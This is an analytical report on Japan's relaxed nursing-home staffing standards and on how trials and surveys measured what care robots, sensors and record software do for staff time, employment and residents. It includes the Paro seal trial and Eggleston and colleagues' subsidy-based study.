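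To get the exemption, a home must use several kinds of technology, divide the work sensibly among its staff, and then try out the new arrangements for at least three months. A committee that includes care workers must confirm from data that the quality of care has not fallen and that the staff's work has become lighter. The home sends the data to its licensing authority. It must also give staff proper breaks, train them, check the machines regularly with the manufacturer, and keep visiting residents who need visits. In emergencies it relies partly on people who are at home, mainly staff who live nearby, and they must be able to come in at short notice.

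During the three-month trial, the home must keep to the ordinary staffing standard, which protects residents if the machines work poorly. But the data then come from a home with its usual number of workers. A home with exactly 20 workers can show that 20 people with sensors give good care and find the work easier, and then use that result to run with 18. Only checks after the change can show whether 18 are enough. According to the health ministry's plan for its 2025 survey, the panel on care fees had asked for such checks, covering residents' safety, quality of care and the burden on staff. The survey's main questionnaire goes to the homes' managers.

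The night staffing rules had loosened earlier. Homes can earn a separate add-on payment by having one more night worker than the law requires. From fiscal 2018, 0.9 of an extra worker was enough if at least 15% of residents had monitors. In fiscal 2021 the government lowered that threshold to 10% and allowed 0.6 of an extra worker in homes where every resident had a monitor and all the night staff had intercoms or similar devices.

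In the same year, Japan reduced the basic night staffing requirement for traditional special nursing homes, the kind without small living units, if they had monitors for every resident. A home with 26 to 60 residents could go from two night workers to 1.6. The count averages hours over the night, so the second worker can be absent for part of it, but someone must always be there. Geriatric health facilities gained a similar option in 2024.

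Losing part of a night worker's hours may matter more to a resident than losing a tenth of the staff overall. If one of two night workers leaves for a few hours, the other has to answer every alarm and can't help two residents at once.

### A home with 60 residents

For 60 residents who need care, the ordinary standard requires 20 full-time equivalents (60 ÷ 3) and the relaxed standard requires 18 (20 × 0.9). The home could therefore employ two fewer people, which would save about 606,000 yen a month at the average monthly pay of 303,000 yen, not counting the employer's insurance contributions.

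The larger add-on would bring the same home 60 × 100 = 6,000 units, or about 60,000 yen a month, and the smaller one about 6,000 yen. For a home that employs exactly the legal minimum, permission to employ two fewer workers is worth ten times as much as the larger add-on. If the home had bought its 60 sensors with the three-quarter subsidy, the larger add-on would take 50 months to cover the home's share of the price.

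Most homes have more staff than the legal minimum, though. These numbers for 60 residents are based on average staffing at the three main types of home, as given in the health ministry's May 2025 review of its targets.

| | Residents per worker | Full-time equivalents for 60 residents |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed minimum, private care homes | 3.3 | 18 |
| Ordinary legal minimum | 3.0 | 20 |
| Average private care home | 2.6 | 23 |
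| Average geriatric health facility | 2.2 | 27 |
| Average special nursing home | 2.0 | 30 |

The average private care home could already drop three workers without seeking permission or buying sensors. It hasn't, probably because it needs them. Twenty people working 40 hours a week provide 800 hours, and a week has 168, so an average of 4.8 people are at work at any moment, before accounting for holidays and sickness. They have to cover meals, baths, medicines, records and nights. With 18 people, the average would be 4.3.

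A lower minimum therefore has no immediate effect on a home that needs 23 people to get through the week, but it matters to a home close to the limit. If such a home has 20 workers, two resign and nobody applies, under the ordinary rule it risks a cut in its fees or has to stop taking residents. With the exemption it can carry on. An operator that only wants to save two salaries can also use the exemption, because the conditions don't require a home to rehire when applicants return.

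The national averages give little sign that a decade of subsidies has reduced staffing. Across the three types, there were about 2.2 residents per worker in both fiscal 2015 and fiscal 2022. Those years came before the exemption, and many homes had few machines, so the figures don't measure what happens when a whole home has sensors. They suggest that something other than the legal minimum, such as the work itself or the difficulty of keeping staff, has determined how many people most homes employ.

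### What the official targets count

In December 2023 the government adopted targets for care providers. These are the ones that describe results rather than training courses held or machines bought.

| Result | Starting point | 2026 | 2029 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtime per month | 6.4 hours | No increase | No increase | No increase |
| Paid leave taken per year | 7.4 days | 8.4 days | 10.9 days | At least the all-industry average |
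| Staff turnover | 15.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% | No higher than the all-industry average |
| Cut in total working hours, most advanced providers | – | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Staffing flexibility | Fiscal 2023 ratio | 1.3% | 8.1% | 33.2% |

The "most advanced providers" are those with the larger add-on or the relaxed staffing standard. Under further targets, a growing share of the providers with machines should do better than others on overtime, leave and turnover.

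None of these results concerns residents. There are no targets for falls, sleep, wellbeing, time outdoors or time with other people. Residents may still benefit if their carers are less tired and stay in the job longer. The ministry expects the quality of care to improve as more homes claim the add-ons. Only the larger payment requires WHO-5 scores, and only for a few people in each home. The ministry acknowledges this weakness and, after members of the fee panel said the measures needed more work, planned research for fiscal 2025 on how to track the effects on care quality without overburdening homes.

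Some of the targets are easy to meet. Staff turnover had already fallen to 13.9% by the 2024 update, below the target for 2029. The share of providers with technology is supposed to rise from 29% to 90% by 2029, but prefectural officials doubted the data, which came from an optional question in a public database. A provider could answer yes if it had tablets.

Homes can't meet the target of a 25% cut in total hours by reducing overtime alone, if the target is measured as in the add-on, where homes report hours per worker. A worker with 160 contracted hours and 6.4 hours of overtime a month would save less than 4% by doing no overtime. A 25% cut would take about 42 hours off her month. Either she works much shorter contracted hours, possibly for less pay, or the home counts the saving across the whole staff and needs fewer people. The ministry takes the 25% figure from trials in fiscal 2022.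 It estimates that monitors alone save 17 minutes per night worker, a small fraction of a night shift.

A separate plan of June 2025 aims for a 20% saving in working time across care by 2040. That would reduce the number of care workers Japan expects to need from 2.72 million to about 2.18 million, almost the same number as in 2022. The plan would then mean looking after more people with today's workforce, without anyone having to lose a job. But each worker would look after more people, which may feel to a resident much like a staff cut.

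"Staffing flexibility" is the target that matters most here and the hardest to interpret. The ministry defines it as the rate of change in staffing since the fiscal 2023 survey, for special nursing homes, geriatric health facilities and private care homes. The definition doesn't give the direction of the change, but the same review says homes may eventually have to run with fewer staff than now, so the target almost certainly means fewer staff per resident. The ministry also doesn't say whether the 33.2% is a rise in residents per worker or a fall in workers per resident, which would mean different staffing levels.

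| | Residents per worker, fiscal 2023 | 2040, if residents per worker rise 33.2% | 2040, if workers per resident fall 33.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special nursing homes | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Geriatric health facilities | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Private care homes | 2.6 | 3.5 | 3.9 |

For a special nursing home with 60 residents, the target would cut staff from 30 full-time equivalents to between 20 and 22.5, a loss of 7.5 to 10 workers. The relaxed standard would allow a private care home at the legal minimum to drop two. The step for 2026 amounts to less than half a worker, and the step for 2029 to a little over two.

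If every type of home changed at the same rate, the average private care home would have more residents per worker than even the relaxed standard permits. Meeting the target would therefore require either loosening the law further or making larger staffing cuts in the non-profit homes, which on paper have the most staff to spare. On the milder reading, the simple average of the three types would rise from about 2.3 residents per worker to 3.0. That figure may be a coincidence, but it is today's legal minimum for staffing and would become the normal level.

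### The dispute over the ratio

The debate over the staffing standard became prominent in 2021, when the government's regulatory reform panel considered whether homes with sensors could manage with fewer staff. Large private operators that had invested in the technology supported a change. The most often mentioned ratio was one worker for every four residents. At that ratio, a home with 60 residents would need 15 full-time equivalents instead of 20.

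Trade unions and care organisations objected that most homes already needed more staff than the law required. They argued that a sensor can alert a worker when someone gets up but can't take that person to the toilet, and that heavier work would drive away staff whom homes were struggling to keep. The average ratios support the first point. They also weaken the case that a looser rule would be dangerous everywhere, because a home that needs 23 workers will still need them if the minimum falls from 20 to 18.

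The ministry replied that any change had to rest on evidence about residents' safety, the quality of care and the burden on staff. It ran trials in fiscal 2022, and the rule that followed is a compromise. The rule lowers the requirement by a tenth instead of a quarter, for one type of home, after a trial period. It establishes that machines can replace some of the legally required staff, which was a gain for those who wanted a looser ratio. The safeguards were a concession to opponents, and non-profit homes stayed outside the daytime exemption.

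Pressure to relax staffing rules further has continued, partly because workers are scarce. The health ministry's *「2040年に向けたサービス提供体制等のあり方」検討会 中間とりまとめ（概要）*, a summary of an April 2025 interim report on care in 2040, suggests more flexible staffing standards in mountainous and depopulated areas. Later that month, three expert members of the regulatory reform panel's health and care group took up the proposal in a paper on adapting care to local conditions. The argument from scarcity would hold even without machines. In a town that is losing its working-age population, residents may have to choose between a home with thin staffing and no home nearby. The argument is much weaker in a city where an operator could find staff by paying more.

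Operators have also called for care fees that reward homes where robots and software are well established, according to notes from a dialogue on digital reform published by the Cabinet Secretariat (内閣官房). The notes also record that some care staff dislike the idea of "productivity" in care because they worry about changing the way they work. Higher fees for homes that already have the technology would do little to help those that can't afford it.

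The staffing exemption was still under discussion in December 2025, when the health ministry presented the current rules and their use to the regulatory reform panel's group on health and care. The next regular fee revision is due in fiscal 2027, and the ministry is collecting evidence for it this year through trials in homes that receive either add-on and private care homes that use the relaxed standard. It plans to assess residents' daily functioning, cognition and motivation as well as the staff's hours, breaks and anxiety, which is a much better range of measures than the official targets.

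The trials may be too short to show slower effects and too late to inform the next fee change. The first measurements were planned for June 2026, with follow-ups in August and October, so they can catch an early change in workload but are unlikely to catch residents' slow decline or a rise in resignations. Analysis is planned for January 2027. The government settled the previous fee change at the end of December 2025, and if it follows the same calendar, it will decide on the next one before the results are ready.

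## What timed trials measured, and what they left out

The case for subsidising particular devices rests partly on how many minutes they save. According to the health ministry's June 2026 slides, monitoring devices save each night worker 17 minutes on direct care and rounds, record software saves about six minutes a shift, and transfer aids cut nine minutes of moving time from each toilet visit. All three figures come from trials in fiscal 2022 and 2023.

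### How a time study works

The trials ran time studies before and after homes introduced a device, similar to the time study required for the larger add-on. The ministry's March 2023 report describes the study that produced the 17-minute figure. That study covered 38 homes: 20 special nursing homes, 13 geriatric health facilities and five group homes for people with dementia. Ten homes got monitors for the first time, for about a tenth of their residents. Another 18 added to the monitors they had, and the other ten put one on every bed.

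Night staff filled in a form from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m. on five nights before the change and on five nights in each of two later rounds. They assigned every minute to one of 13 categories. Direct care included moving residents, helping them use the toilet, responding to behaviour such as wandering, and supporting daily life. Indirect work included rounds, records and checking the monitors. Conversation had no category of its own and counted as support for daily life, along with helping people to bed.

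The study had no comparison group. Homes kept the first logs between June and September and the last between November and January, with coronavirus outbreaks in between, so the season or an outbreak could have changed the work as much as the monitors did. The homes were also unusually willing to take part, since the organisers approached those that had registered to test devices or had taken part before. The organisers planned to ask manufacturers to suggest more homes if needed. The ministry paid for the loan of the extra devices and removed them afterwards.

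### Seventeen minutes less of what?

The ministry's November 2023 paper compares 277 records from before the change with 248 from after it. Direct care and rounds together took about 17 minutes less per worker per night.

Adding the change in time spent on rounds to the change in time spent with residents hides where a saving came from. A home where rounds take 30 minutes less and workers spend 13 minutes more with residents would report a saving of 17 minutes. So would a home where rounds take as long as before and workers spend 17 minutes less with residents. But the ministry's September 2023 paper defines productivity in care as putting the time saved into direct care, so that staff and residents have more time together, and by that definition the second home has failed.

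Less direct care at night can still be good for a resident. If a sensor shows that she is awake and a worker takes her to the toilet in time, nobody has to change her sheets at three in the morning. The participating homes hoped for this kind of reduction, and recorded fewer room visits after the change. But total direct care time also falls when a worker cuts a conversation short.

The 17 minutes also exclude time spent on the monitors, which the form lists separately. If a worker walks less but spends ten more minutes looking at a screen, the official saving stays the same.

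Results for individual homes varied widely around the average. The ministry's March 2025 report combines five years of trials in 152 homes. The time spent on direct care and rounds stayed the same or rose in 30% of homes, and fell by more than 30% in 17% of them. Adding more monitors did not reliably reduce this time. Of the 30 homes that added monitors for more than 30% of their beds, 13 had no reduction, compared with 10 of the 39 that added them for up to 10% of beds.

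The ministry's April 2023 summary fits a curve to results from 111 homes. The curve estimates that direct care and rounds take about 279 minutes a night with no monitors, 237 minutes when about two-thirds of beds have one, and 246 minutes when all of them do. This type of curve has to bend somewhere, so the small rise at the end may not be real. Even so, the curve shows no time saved by equipping the last third of beds, although the larger productivity add-on and the relaxed night staffing rules both require monitors for every resident.

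These savings are also small compared with the staffing changes that the rules allow. A home would need about 35 night workers, each saving 17 minutes, to free one ten-hour shift. The 2021 rule that lets some homes go from two night workers to 1.6 cuts four staff hours from a ten-hour night, while two workers saving 17 minutes each free 34 minutes. Even going from no monitors to full coverage on the curve would free only about 65 minutes. A home that used the whole allowance would have to take the rest from time when night staff were resting or waiting, or do less.

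### Where the saved time went

The ten homes with monitors on every bed tested how many residents one worker could look after. During the trial, they kept the same number of staff, including at night, and a colleague stepped in when tasks overlapped.

Trials that two private operators ran themselves in the same programme give a better idea of how time can be spent. Sompo Care took part with twelve homes and Charm Care with three. The April 2023 summary divides their night shifts as follows.

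| | Direct care | Indirect work | Slack time | Breaks, standby and other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sompo Care, before | 34% | 17% | 36% | 14% |
| Sompo Care, after | 30% | 14% | 41% | 14% |
| Charm Care, before | 47.6% | 42.8% | not separate | 9.6% |
| Charm Care, after | 52.7% | 26.2% | not separate | 21.1% |

Over Sompo's eleven-hour night, direct care fell by about 26 minutes per worker and slack time grew by about 33. The ministry describes slack time as time for improving care, and staff reported using it to talk with residents, take them for walks and plan activities, though much of that must happen during the day. At Charm, a ten-hour night included about half an hour more direct care and over an hour more rest, standby and other time, so residents and workers both seem to have gained.

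Neither result isolates the effect of monitors, because both operators changed several things at once. Charm also brought in more absorbent nappies, and night-time changes fell from 2.2 to 1.4 per resident. That should mean less broken sleep, provided the nappies work as well as intended. Scores for the risk of pressure sores worsened for about 10% of the residents assessed and stayed the same or improved for the rest.

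Sompo's daytime figures look better for residents, with direct care rising from 43% to 49% of each care worker's time and indirect work falling from 26% to 17%. But the operator had moved some care workers into a separate group that did the cleaning, bed-making and serving. Regular care workers' total working time fell to 76% of the original total for all staff, while the separate group worked another 17% and assistants 1%, so the home as a whole saved about 6%. The government's 25% target for cuts in working hours, drawn from these fiscal 2022 trials, is close to Sompo's headline figure of 24%, which counts only regular care workers. If the target comes from Sompo's result, most of the saving is work that other staff took over.

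Time saved at night may be hard to use. The ministry's March 2026 report describes a home in Fukuoka prefecture where monitors had reduced night rounds, but staff had no other work to do at that hour. The home planned to use the time to analyse accidents and near misses. That may prevent falls, but it doesn't help a resident who is awake and lonely that night.

The welfare organisation Zenkoukai instead set out to learn what helps residents sleep in its two homes. It combined sensor data with care records and found that residents who joined social activities at least five times a month slept 6.8 hours a night, compared with 5.5 for the others. This does not prove that activities improve sleep, because healthier people may both sleep better and join in more. Zenkoukai still acted on the finding. According to the April 2023 summary, the share of care devoted to social activities, such as making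 sweets together, rose from 0.2% to 11.4%, though these figures come from only five workers' logs. Other homes used the same kind of sensor to avoid visits, but Zenkoukai's findings gave it a reason to spend more time with residents.

### Six minutes of records and nine minutes of lifting

The saving on records comes from nine homes where workers switched from computers to smartphones and headsets, typing or dictating notes as they worked. Time spent on records, documents and coordination fell by about six minutes per worker per shift. An earlier summary of the same trial included only homes that had made smartphones their main way of keeping records. That is a reasonable way to test what the software can do, but a home deciding whether to buy it also needs to know how often the switch fails.

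When the ministry asked 81 staff how they had used the time saved, 69% mentioned communicating with residents, 68% helping them use the toilet, and 68% records and coordination, so some of the time may have gone back into paperwork. Speech recognition helped foreign workers, whose Japanese colleagues no longer had to enter notes for them. Other staff complained that it misheard them and they had to retype the text. Software has improved since 2022, and a current system might save more time. That still wouldn't show whether a worker with six spare minutes spends them with a resident.

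The estimated saving of nine staff minutes per toilet visit comes from five residents, with 14 visits before the change and 15 after it. Before the change, two workers moved each resident and a visit took about 8.6 minutes, which the trial counted as 17.2 staff minutes. With a free-standing transfer aid, one worker took 8.2 minutes. Visits were therefore about as long for residents as before, and almost all the saving came from using one worker instead of two. In the trial's broader staff logs, the total time spent moving residents and helping them use the toilet increased.

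In the fiscal 2022 trial of such aids, the combined time for direct care and preparing the machine rose by about 12 minutes per worker. Somewhat fewer workers had moderate or severe back pain, although a five-day test showed no large change in how strenuous they found the work.

Whether wearable lifting aids save time depends on which tasks are counted. The April 2023 summary reports that time spent moving residents, including putting the device on and taking it off, rose from 31.7 to 38.6 minutes by day and from 35.2 to 44.5 by night. The November 2023 paper counts all direct care plus the time for putting on the device, and reports a fall of about five minutes. Both can be true if workers spent at least 12 minutes less on other direct care, such as washing, feeding or talking. In that case, the device saved time overall only because residents got less of that care.

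### Fewer workers, with others on standby

The trials behind the relaxed staffing standard were more ambitious, testing whether a private care home could look after people well with fewer staff than the law required. Twelve Sompo homes took part in fiscal 2022, and five homes run by three other operators followed in fiscal 2023. In one Sompo home, the number of residents per worker rose from 2.66 to 3.25, and in another from 2.98 to 3.30. The average across the five later homes rose only from 2.73 to 2.86, and one home's ratio did not change.

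The ministry cited the highest ratio any home had reached when it set the relaxed minimum of 3.3 residents per worker. It acknowledged that the trials had found no significant correlation between a home's staffing and its residents, staff or technology. Another home therefore cannot use the trials to determine whether it could manage with so few workers.

The homes kept enough staff in the building to meet the ordinary standard, but the missing workers waited there without working. A worker alone with two ringing alarms will feel very differently if a colleague is waiting down the corridor.

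The fiscal 2025 trials described in the March 2026 report repeated much of this design. Twelve private care homes logged their work on five weekdays before the change and five in each of two later rounds, so the logs leave out weekends. The homes aimed for 3.33 residents per worker. Staff who did only indirect work or were on standby did not count towards the ratio, although they could help in an emergency. The ministry had looked for homes already active in improving their workplaces.

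The organisers hypothesised that total hours and overtime would fall, direct care would take up a larger share of the remaining hours, homes would run below the staffing standard, and the burden on staff would lighten. For residents, they expected only that satisfaction would not get worse. The share of hours spent on direct care is a better measure than the 17-minute figure, but it can also mislead. If a worker's shift shrinks from eight hours to six and direct care rises from 50% to 60% of it, residents get 3.6 hours of direct care instead of four.

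Care workers asked residents the questions in the questionnaires and recorded their replies. Each resident was meant to have the same worker every time, to keep the answers consistent and easier to compare. But a resident may hesitate to tell the person who washes her that the care has got worse. The 13 members of the expert committee came from universities, research institutes, professional bodies and providers' associations. None represented a residents' or families' organisation.

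A separate set of trials, at nine sites, tested whether AI could lighten the staff's work while maintaining the quality of care. These trials covered home care, visiting nursing, rehabilitation and day services. Another trial tested voice input for records in nursing homes. None of them dealt with a resident alone in her room at night, the situation where a deployer's choices may matter most. The report does include one relevant case, a private care home in Tochigi prefecture whose AI cameras had often detected falls only after they happened. The home asked a manufacturer to help develop a system that would detect the first signs of someone getting up. Time saved would be a poor measure of that system, because a useful early warning sends a worker to the room.

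### A robot seal and a soft toy

*Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) began with residents' behaviour and feelings. The researchers studied Paro, a robot that looks like a baby seal and weighs about as much as a newborn. It responds to people by moving its tail and flippers, opening and closing its eyes, and making sounds. Earlier small trials had linked it to less anxiety, loneliness and medication use, but many had weak designs.

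The trial covered 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. A computer assigned whole homes at random, so that residents in the same home would not come across different treatments. Nine homes received Paro, ten received the same seal with its robotic features switched off, and nine continued with usual care. Comparing Paro with the switched-off seal separates the effect of the robotics from that of having something soft to hold.

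Three afternoons a week for ten weeks, research assistants left each resident alone with the seal for 15 minutes. They asked for the resident's agreement every time, which is not done with sensors under mattresses. Trained coders then used videos to time how long residents looked, spoke, smiled or showed agitation. Care staff separately rated each resident's agitation over the previous two weeks.

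The table gives the results after ten weeks as effect sizes, which are the differences between groups relative to how much residents vary. Moyle and colleagues treat 0.2 as small, 0.6 as medium and 0.8 as large.

| Outcome | Paro compared with switched-off seal | Paro compared with usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | More (0.61) | Not applicable |
| Speaking to or about it | More (0.29) | Not applicable |
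| Pleasure | No clear difference | More (0.20) |
| Agitation on video | No clear difference | Less (0.12) |
| Agitation rated by staff | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The robotics clearly held people's attention. There is much less evidence that they improved mood or reduced agitation more than the soft toy did. Residents with Paro showed slightly more anger than those in usual care in weeks one and five, but not in week ten. With so many comparisons, some differences will arise by chance.

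The two measures of agitation may disagree because they cover different periods. The videos compared the minutes before a session with the minutes during it, while staff rated two whole weeks. Paro could calm someone for a quarter of an hour, and the effect could be gone by dinner time. A short effect might be enough for a home that wants to give residents a pleasant afternoon, but a home that wants quieter evenings or fewer calls on its staff has less reason to buy one.

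Averages can also hide the fact that one person loves the seal and another dislikes it. A companion paper, *Using a therapeutic companion robot for dementia symptoms in long-term care* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017), went back to the videos to examine individual responses. *The Cost-Effectiveness of Using PARO, a Therapeutic Robotic Seal, to Reduce Agitation* (Mervin, Moyle and colleagues) used the same trial to compare costs, with agitation and medication use as the outcomes. A deployer would also want to know the cost, but here that comes after whether residents benefit.

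Random assignment makes this trial much better than the Japanese studies at showing a device's effects, but no better at showing how a home will use one. Research assistants delivered and collected the seals, and residents received about 26 of the 30 planned sessions. In an ordinary home, a care worker would have to find time to do this, or might leave a resident with the seal because she had no time to stay. The trial's main outcomes did not include how long staff spent with residents, so it cannot show whether a robot adds to human company or replaces it.

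### Choosing what to count

Members of the panel that advises on care fees noticed some of these gaps in 2023. They asked for evidence of what monitors do for residents, and noted that results varied widely between homes and that some staff had reported more work and exhaustion. One member suggested subsidizing devices with positive results, but whether a result is positive depends on the outcome chosen. Monitors do well on minutes saved and free-standing transfer aids do badly, but that measure leaves out any effect on workers' backs or on how much company residents have.

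The choice of device can also reflect a sponsor's purpose. In trials that Kanagawa University of Human Services (2025) analysed for Kanagawa Prefecture, the contractor gave preference to products from companies based in the prefecture. Unlike most of the national summaries, the analysis adjusted for workers' age, sex and experience, but such adjustments cannot show whether a product from elsewhere would have suited a home's residents better.

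Researchers could combine the strengths of these designs by assigning monitors to homes at random, logging conversation separately from washing and toileting, and having someone other than the care staff interview residents. They would also need to return after a year or two, once the advisers had left and some workers had resigned, to see whether the homes had replaced those workers. The ministry's fiscal 2025 programme does some of this by following up 20 earlier participants, including on staffing. These homes volunteered for a trial and agreed to be studied again, so they may not resemble a home that buys the same sensors because it cannot fill its night shift.

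## What happened to jobs and care quality in homes that adopted robots

Homes in the timed trials had volunteered, and most kept their usual number of staff until the trial ended. Surveys of ordinary homes cover managers who bought robots for their own reasons and could then hire or cut staff as they liked. Two studies based on such surveys, by overlapping groups of economists, found more workers in homes with robots. This makes them the strongest evidence against the claim that care robots mainly serve to cut costs.

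### Which homes bought robots

Eggleston and colleagues analysed replies from 857 special nursing homes and geriatric health facilities to a 2017 national survey by the Care Work Foundation. Of these homes, 26% had at least one robot. Monitoring devices were the most common, in 15% of homes, compared with 8% for transfer aids and 3% for communication robots.

Homes with robots had 47.7 care workers on average, compared with 40.4 in homes without. But they also had more residents, slightly more of whom needed heavy care, and were more likely to have a personnel manager. Other things being equal, a home that was raising wages to keep its staff was 9 percentage points more likely to own a robot. These early buyers look more like employers trying to keep their workers than managers trying mainly to cut their wage bill.

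After Eggleston and colleagues adjusted for these differences and for the local labour market, homes with robots still had 3–8% more staff, depending on the type of worker. But this comparison can overstate the robots' effect on employment, because a well-run home may both buy robots and attract workers. It can also understate the effect, because a home may buy robots when it can't find workers.

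### Using subsidies to find the effect

To get round this problem, Eggleston and colleagues used an instrumental variable, something that influences whether a home buys a robot but is otherwise unrelated to how many people it employs. They took the number of robots each prefecture planned to subsidise in 2017 and divided it by the prefecture's number of nursing homes. The result ranged from zero to 1.16 robots per home, with an average of 0.21. Homes that applied early enough typically received half the price of each robot, up to 100,000 yen.

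The calculation starts with the plans' effect on robot purchases. One more planned robot per home raised the chance that a home had a robot by 43 percentage points, so the average plan of 0.21 robots per home raised it by about 9 points. The published estimates also imply that homes in a prefecture with the average plan had about 2.5% more care workers than similar homes in a prefecture with no plan. If the subsidy affected staffing only by getting those 9 homes in 100 to buy a robot, the whole increase must have happened in those homes, which would then have about 28% more care workers each (2.5 ÷ 0.09).

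The table compares the two methods. "Unclear" means that the difference could plausibly be due to chance.

| Staff | Homes with robots, after adjustment | Estimated effect using subsidies |
|---|---|---|
| All care workers | 4% more (unclear) | 28% more |
| All nurses | 7% more | 39% more |
| All staff | 6% more (unclear) | 26% more |
| Regular care workers | 3% more (unclear) | 8% fewer (unclear) |
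| Regular nurses | 7% more (unclear) | No change |
| Non-regular care workers | 8% more (unclear) | 106% more |
| Non-regular nurses | 4% more (unclear) | 78% more |

The average home in the survey had 80 staff, including 42 care workers and eight nurses. For a home of that size, the estimates amount to about 20 more staff, including 12 more care workers and three more nurses. The increase was entirely among non-regular employees, who have fixed-term, part-time or otherwise flexible contracts and usually get fewer benefits. The number of non-regular care workers roughly doubled, from about 12.

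The estimate for regular care workers is much less precise, and is compatible with anything from a loss of about a quarter to a gain of about a sixth. The study found no sign that robots reduced the number of people employed, but it can't rule out that homes replaced some permanent staff with people on flexible contracts.

### Did workers stay longer?

About a third of managers surveyed said that keeping staff was a problem. Under the subsidy method, having a robot lowered the chance that a manager said this by 26 percentage points, which would nearly eliminate the problem. The ordinary comparison shows a difference of less than two points.

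Managers' opinions are also only indirect evidence that workers stay. In an appendix to the May 2026 working paper, Eggleston and colleagues measured the rate at which care workers left and found no clear effect from robots. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, has an undated summary of a talk in which Eggleston and Lee used the same method but found that robots had little effect on total staffing and increased turnover among regular care workers. The talk probably described an early version of the study, and the change shows that the findings depend on analytical choices.

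Surveys also suggest that robots made the work easier. In a January 2020 survey of more than 700 managers, also by Eggleston and colleagues, over 85% agreed that transfer aids reduced workers' physical burden, and 72% agreed that monitoring devices relieved mental stress. In a separate government survey, only 42% of workers who had used monitoring devices said the devices reduced their psychological burden, and 32% said they made fewer visits to residents' rooms. The gap may partly reflect differences in how the questions were worded, but managers also had a reason to think well of devices they had chosen.

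### How far to trust the numbers

Although the study covers 857 homes, the instrument varies only between Japan's 47 prefectures. The result therefore depends on whether prefectures with large robot plans differed from the others in some way that also affected staffing. Eggleston and colleagues compared prefectures that offered subsidies with those that didn't and found no clear differences in age, income, unemployment or the supply of care workers. This is reassuring, but comparing only 47 prefectures on about 20 characteristics could easily miss a difference that matters.

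The way officials drew up the plans is a bigger worry. According to the appendix by Eggleston and colleagues, municipalities first asked nursing homes which robots they intended to buy. Prefectures combined the answers into a plan, which the central government reviewed before setting a budget. Eggleston and colleagues think this process makes the plans reasonably independent of any one home's staffing. But a prefecture where many homes were expanding or reorganising their work would probably have reported more interest in robots, and those homes might have hired more part-time staff even without robots.

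Even a small bias of this kind would matter, because the method attributes a small difference between prefectures to a small share of homes. If one of the 2.5 percentage points came from something other than robots, such as a local recruitment drive, the estimated effect would fall from 28% to about 17%. The analysis adjusts for other prefectural spending on recruitment and care facilities, but some recruitment efforts don't appear in a budget.

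Some of the checks support the result. Using the previous year's subsidy plans as the instrument gives estimates of 32% more care workers and 43% more nurses. The survey may also have counted staff who worked in a home's day centre or visited people in their own homes. Adjusting for the services each home offered lowers the estimated increase in care workers to 23%, which is still large.

Before Eggleston and colleagues adjust for how many residents a home has and how much care they need, robots have no clear effect on the total number of care workers, and the number of regular care workers falls by more than a third. The adjustment is necessary because a home with more residents needs more staff. A gain in total care workers appears only after it, and the loss of regular jobs becomes too uncertain to support a conclusion. Non-regular jobs rise with or without the adjustment.

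The estimates for particular devices are hard to believe. The method gives 154% more non-regular care workers for monitoring and communication robots, and 294% more for transfer aids. The second figure would mean that a home adopting transfer aids hires almost three new non-regular workers for each one it already has. The instrument can't separate the types of device, so the estimate for each type includes the effects of the others. The shift towards flexible jobs is therefore much more credible than any estimate of its size.

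### How could a full home pay for so many people?

If the 12 extra care workers each worked 20 hours a week at 965 yen an hour, the average for hourly-paid care workers in the survey, they would cost about a million yen a month. A single subsidy of 100,000 yen would cover three days of that cost. The homes could not raise their prices, and most were nearly full. Eggleston and colleagues found no clear effect of robots on revenue growth, and their estimate was negative.

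The 2021 version of the study offers a possible answer. In it, Eggleston and colleagues reported that robots lowered regular nurses' monthly pay by about 22%, or roughly 76,000 yen at the average wage. Wages also fell by 7.7 percentage points as a share of the home's revenue. A home that had spent 65% of its revenue on wages, for example, would now spend 57.3%. If its revenue stayed the same, its wage bill would be 12% smaller, and dividing that among 26% more people would mean about 30% less pay per person.

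Nurses are only a tenth of the staff, so lower pay for nurses can't explain a fall of that size, but shorter hours could. A home with 12 part-timers who each work 30 hours a week gets 360 hours from them, and so does a home with 24 part-timers who each work 15. If the second home also loses two regular workers, it has ten more employees than the first but fewer hours of care. It could report that robots had created jobs and still save money on labour.

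The survey did not record hours, so nobody can check whether this happened. Eggleston and colleagues acknowledge that full-time-equivalent staffing may not have changed and that the effect on hours per resident is unknown. The health ministry's national averages, which count full-time equivalents, stayed at about 2.2 residents per worker between fiscal 2015 and 2022. If another 30% of homes had adopted robots in those years and each had gained 28% more full-time equivalents, the average would have fallen to about 2.0, other things being equal. Worsening shortages could have hidden some of this improvement, but the averages are not evidence of a large rise in hours.

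The article published in August 2026 does not mention the fall in nurses' pay or the fall in the wage share. It does refer readers to the appendix of the May 2026 working paper, which still contains the pay result. The estimated fall there for all monthly-paid nurses is about 27% after every adjustment.

The fall in pay is no more certain than the rise in jobs, since both estimates rely on the same instrument. The ordinary comparison shows nurses' pay only 1% lower in homes with robots, a difference that could be due to chance. Managers also chose which employees' wages to report. Neither method shows a clear effect on care workers' pay, perhaps because they earned little more than the minimum wage, so their pay could not fall far.

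Whether nurses were worse off depends on how their work changed along with their pay. In 2021 Eggleston and colleagues suggested that sensors had reduced the need for night rounds, so nurses may have worked fewer night shifts and lost the extra pay for them. Some may also have moved to shorter hours. A nurse with small children might welcome either change, but one who relied on the night allowance would not. In the same survey, over 60% of non-regular nurses and care workers in special nursing homes did not want to become regular employees. Flexible jobs are therefore not necessarily bad for workers, although some may have preferred them only because a regular post would have meant nights and overtime.

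Residents may care more about which staff come into their room than about what type of contract those staff have. A woman with dementia who used to know the 12 part-timers on her floor might now see 24, each half as often. But a part-timer who can manage the work because a machine does the lifting may stay for years. The 2017 survey can't distinguish between these cases.

### Restraints, pressure ulcers and falls

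The 2017 survey did not measure care outcomes. Eggleston and colleagues infer from higher nurse numbers and fewer complaints about retention that quality may have improved, or at least did not suffer. Stanford's Shorenstein APARC gave its news release about the study a much more confident headline, *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*.

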